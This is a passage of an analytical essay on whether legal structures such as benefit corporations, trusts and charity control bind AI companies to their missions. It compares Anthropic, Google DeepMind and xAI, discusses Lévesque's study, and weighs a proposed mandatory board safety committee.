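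Amodei's account of his strategy also weakens the case for the legal form. He argues that responsible practices attract recruits, and that competitors then copy those practices to keep up. If he is right, much of what looks like sacrifice is an investment that an ordinary board could approve.

The new scaling policy fits Lévesque's conclusion that AI companies put financial interest first, but the Pentagon refusal does not, unless Anthropic expected to earn back what the blacklist cost it. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) gives a more accurate summary. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced by circumstances.

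Both explanations can be true, since the law can permit what the founders choose. The evidence so far suggests that the choices came from the founders, because management led all three and no trustee or director is known to have overruled it. The absence of a known overruling is weak evidence, though, because directors often settle disagreements before a vote, and managers may drop a plan they expect the board to reject.

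Stronger evidence would come from a case in which the people responsible for protecting the purpose overruled the founders. The trustees might refuse to approve a Risk Report that relied on rivals' behavior, or insist on an outside review that management opposed. The four directors elected by the trust might vote to hold back a model that Amodei wanted to release. Board minutes, which stockholders can now try to obtain, could reveal less visible cases, such as a longer delay than management had proposed. If Anthropic kept accepting commercial losses for the sake of its purpose after most of its founders had left, that would also suggest that its structure, and not only their preferences, was responsible.

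## Google DeepMind and xAI, whose missions have no legal guardian

Google DeepMind and xAI also claim missions larger than profit, but neither answers to a charity or a trust, so their histories help show what such a guardian adds. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, an ordinary for-profit company. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, as a benefit corporation in 2023, and the company gave up that status about a year later.

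### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

Google DeepMind's mission, as Lévesque quotes it, is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity." The company began as DeepMind, a London start-up that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 to build AGI. When Google bought it in 2014, DeepMind gained money and computing power, and its founders tried to keep some control. 9to5Google, citing a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, reported that the deal included an arrangement to limit Google's power over the company. According to Futurism, which drew on the same profile, Hassabis and his original team controlled an ethics board meant to ensure the responsible use of any AGI.

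Such an arrangement is hard to enforce once the sale is complete. Google owned DeepMind and could replace its directors, so anyone trying to enforce the agreement in DeepMind's name would have been suing their own employer. The founders might have had a claim if they had signed the agreement personally, but the public would have had none.

The founders later sought a stronger arrangement. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) excerpts a Wall Street Journal report that their ideas included a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. British nonprofits often use a company limited by guarantee, which has members but no shareholders. Under that structure, Google could have remained DeepMind's funder and customer without owning it.

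Google would have had to give up an asset it had paid for, and nothing obliged it to agree. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. He also said an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, but senior Google executives would fill most seats. The Journal relied on people familiar with the plans, and neither side published the terms. If both press accounts are right, a board controlled by Google executives replaced one controlled by DeepMind's founders.

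In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. DeepMind could have refused the merger if it had had its own members and board.

The directors of DeepMind's British company describe their duty in ordinary commercial terms. In *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement for 2024, they wrote that they had acted "to promote the long-term success of the Company." Section 172 defines success as benefit to a company's members, and DeepMind's only ultimate owner is Google's parent, Alphabet. Directors must also have regard to employees, customers, the community and other interests, but these do not override the owner's. The same section lets a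 company adopt a purpose other than its members' benefit, which its directors must then pursue. DeepMind could therefore have a binding mission without becoming a nonprofit, but only if Alphabet chose to give it one, and Alphabet could later remove it.

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job and became chair. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he also became Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis had negotiated for the unit's independence, but he left no body with the power to defend its mission. That month Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years, along with several senior researchers, to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation (PBC). Google will invest in it and supply its computing, so it evidently accepts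 that legal form for a company outside its own.

DeepMind still does work that benefits the public. It has given away its predictions of the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which biologists all over the world use. An ordinary company can afford to do this when another part of its business makes money. DeepMind's mission is weaker than OpenAI's or Anthropic's because Google can end such giving whenever it likes, and no one outside Google has a right to object.

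### How xAI gave up its benefit status

xAI's mission did have legal force at first. Musk incorporated the company in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment," according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. These are the stock words of benefit corporation statutes, and a brewery could have used them. They mention neither AI nor safety, and they leave out the goal that Musk usually gave for xAI, which was to understand the universe.

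The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its impact every year and to publish a report. Delaware requires neither. But Nevada gave the public no more power to sue than Delaware does. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI jumps on the bandwagon of rich startups* quotes the statute's general rule that "no person may bring an action or assert a claim" against a benefit corporation. The exception is a special proceeding that a director or large shareholder can start.

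xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a report by CNBC. Musk was suing OpenAI in a California state court at the time, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. He withdrew that case in June, before filing the federal lawsuit that went to trial. The two positions were not legally inconsistent, because OpenAI began as a charity and xAI was never one. But he was asking a court to hold a competitor to its original purpose while his own company dropped one.

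No one outside the company had to agree. Nevada's statute follows a model act under which a company needs two-thirds of the votes in every class of stock to end its benefit status. Suppose a founder holds 70% of a start-up's common stock, and five venture funds each hold a fifth of its preferred stock. The founder can carry the common stock alone but needs four of the five funds, so any two of them could block the change. They would have little reason to, because they invest other people's money for profit, and the duty to pursue the mission might one day reduce that profit. A high voting threshold makes a company's purpose harder to change, but it doesn't protect the people the purpose is meant to benefit, because they have no votes.

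A Delaware company can normally change its mission with its board's agreement and a simple majority of shareholder votes. The OpenAI Foundation can veto changes to OpenAI Group's mission, and the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust could refuse to propose a change to Anthropic's, but xAI gave nobody a comparable power.

xAI raised $6 billion from investors in the same month that it dropped its benefit status. The timing invites suspicion, but there is no public evidence that the investors asked for the change. They also had less to gain from it than investors in a Delaware company would have had, because Nevada lets the directors of any corporation consider the interests of society. After May 2024, xAI's directors could still weigh the public good if they wanted to. They no longer had to, and the company no longer owed anyone an annual report on how it was doing.

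The change attracted almost no notice. A year later, in a story about OpenAI, Fortune (2025) still named xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be PBCs. Fan and Nguyen's spring 2025 study of AI start-ups' unusual governance used xAI as one of its three examples. *From Algorithms to Altruism*, a JD Supra legal commentary on xAI's original choice, says the benefit form signals that a company is committed to "doing good" and builds trust with consumers, partners and regulators. That signal is worth much less if a company can withdraw it without telling the people who relied on it. Anyone who wanted to know whether xAI was still a benefit corporation had to check its Nevada filings.

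xAI no longer had a legally binding mission when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took it over in February 2026. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, its directors would have had to consider society's interests in approving the deal. Any mission xAI pursues now depends on SpaceX's management, much as DeepMind's depends on Google's.

A company's legal form is evidently a poor guide to its rank in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's ranking of AI companies. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, but it had dropped the status before the institute published its first index in December 2024, so the change of legal form can't explain a fall between two later editions. Meta, an ordinary corporation, rose from sixth to fourth in the same edition.

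### Lévesque's comparison of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, examined the same issue in a November 2026 study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She describes the legal structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares them with what the companies have done, and considers how outsiders could enforce the missions. She treats the differences between these structures, and the changes in OpenAI's over time, as a chance to see whether structure affects behavior.

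She found that it made little difference. In her view, all three companies started from the belief that AI matters too much to leave to commercial incentives, and all three ended up following the market. She attributes this to their need to keep raising money to train and run their models, because people who supply money on this scale expect a return. By her figures, OpenAI's loss in 2024 was 134% of its revenue, or about $5 billion on $3.7 billion. Anthropic had far more revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

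Lévesque's stronger claim is that the companies always put financial interest first. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested both count against it. *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the study (Lévesque, 2026), makes the weaker claim that structure "alone" does not force companies to pursue their missions. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, because a single costly decision refutes the stronger claim but does not refute the weaker one if the decision came from a founder's convictions.

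The best support for the weaker claim is that companies with different structures have acted alike. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI and all gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Two of the four were ordinary corporations, one was under a charity's control, and one was a PBC with a trust. If those structures had strongly constrained the companies, at least one would probably have kept its ban. But the companies may also have changed their minds about what benefits humanity, since someone who fears an authoritarian state's AI can sincerely favor arming a democracy with better AI. The companies also did not go equally far, as Anthropic kept two limits on military use.

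Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of legal structure, because they also differ in age, size, leadership and products. Comparing OpenAI under its successive structures doesn't isolate that effect either, because between 2019 and 2025 the company also released ChatGPT, replaced most of its board and began to face much stronger competitors, any of which could have made it more commercial.

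Law and competition also push companies toward similar conduct. A safety framework that California requires of every large developer, or a price cut that follows a rival's, reveals little about any one developer's mission. A fairer test would compare how several companies make the same expensive choice at about the same time, when no law dictates what they must do.

Alphabet is the most useful of Lévesque's three cases for testing her explanation. It pays for much of its AI work with profits from search and advertising, so it depends less than OpenAI or Anthropic on raising money from investors. Google DeepMind's mission has not held up noticeably better than theirs, though it should have if the need to raise money were the main pressure on missions. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and removed the promise in 2025. The pressure must also come from competition, from customers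 such as governments, or from directors' ordinary duty to shareholders.

The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* offers an explanation that fits more of these cases, "amoral drift." The term comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who predict that market pressure and weak legal safeguards slowly destroy companies' social missions. The article raises the possibility that AI companies were "solving for the wrong variable" when they limited their shareholders' power. Suppliers and employees can still put pressure on a guardian whom shareholders cannot remove, as they did on OpenAI's board in 2023.

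### Whether a stock market listing gives outsiders more power

Lévesque expects companies to have even less reason to put their missions ahead of profit once they are listed. Ortutay likewise expected pressure to deliver profits to test Anthropic's commitment after its offering. But a listing also lets outsiders use shareholder activism and the disclosure duties of securities law, and Lévesque recommends both to campaigners.

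Activists can buy shares, question directors at annual meetings and put proposals to a vote, but they are unlikely to win at these companies. Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1% of the general vote, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority there through shares that carry ten votes each. Most shareholder proposals in the United States are also only advisory. A proposal can still force a company to explain its decision in public, and a large protest vote can embarrass it.

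Securities law has more force, but it protects investors. Suppose a listed company tells investors that outside experts test every model before release, then skips the tests for one model. When a newspaper reports this, the shares fall from $100 to $90. Investors who bought at $100 could sue for roughly $10 a share. Someone harmed by the untested model could not sue under this law. If the early release had instead brought in customers and raised the share price, the investors would have lost nothing and had no claim, even though the company had broken the same promise.

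This lever therefore works best on specific statements, such as how long a company delayed a training run or who examined a model. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer reviewing a draft prospectus will advise replacing "we will" with "we may," and a cautious description of the mission is harder to enforce than a bold one. Listing should make OpenAI and Anthropic more truthful about what they do for the public, without requiring them to do more.

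### A mandatory safety committee

In the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Fan and Nguyen argue that every AI start-up should be legally required to have a board-level safety committee. They accept that the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were responding to real concerns about safety, but consider the founders' governance structures full of conflicts. They also ask whether companies that write public-good aims into their governance neglect the ordinary work of running a board. Shareholders could not vote away a legal requirement, whereas xAI's shareholders were able to vote away its benefit status. The requirement would also reduce the disadvantage to a careful company, since its competitors would need a committee too.

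The most serious difficulty is who would choose the committee's members. Fan and Nguyen describe how venture investors bargain for board seats and special stock, which they use to influence whom a start-up hires and fires. In one Delaware case they cite, a single fund owned more than 65% of a company's stock and controlled its board. Such a fund would in effect choose the safety committee. The members would know that the fund could remove them, and unless the law made the committee's decisions final, the rest of the board could overrule them.

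*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, an article published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, makes the related criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rearranged formal powers by giving control to people committed to safety. A committee with a veto would still need engineers to explain the risks, and staff whose wealth is in the company's shares could still walk out.

Lawmakers could protect the members from removal and give them a veto. That would resolve the first difficulty, but Fried and Reiter object to guardians whom investors cannot remove. OpenAI's committee partly avoids this problem because it belongs to a charity, but a start-up with only investors has no such body to appoint a committee.

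The proposal's effect also depends on where lawmakers adopt it. US companies choose which state's corporate law governs them and can move if they dislike the rules. Musk moved Tesla and SpaceX from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A requirement limited to start-ups would also miss Google DeepMind, and perhaps Anthropic now that it is listed. A federal rule for every developer of advanced models would solve both problems. Congress did something similar in 2002, when it required listed companies to have audit committees of independent directors. Those committees can check a company's accounts against detailed standards and an outside auditor's opinion. A safety committee would have much less to check a model against, so its value would depend heavily on its members' judgment.
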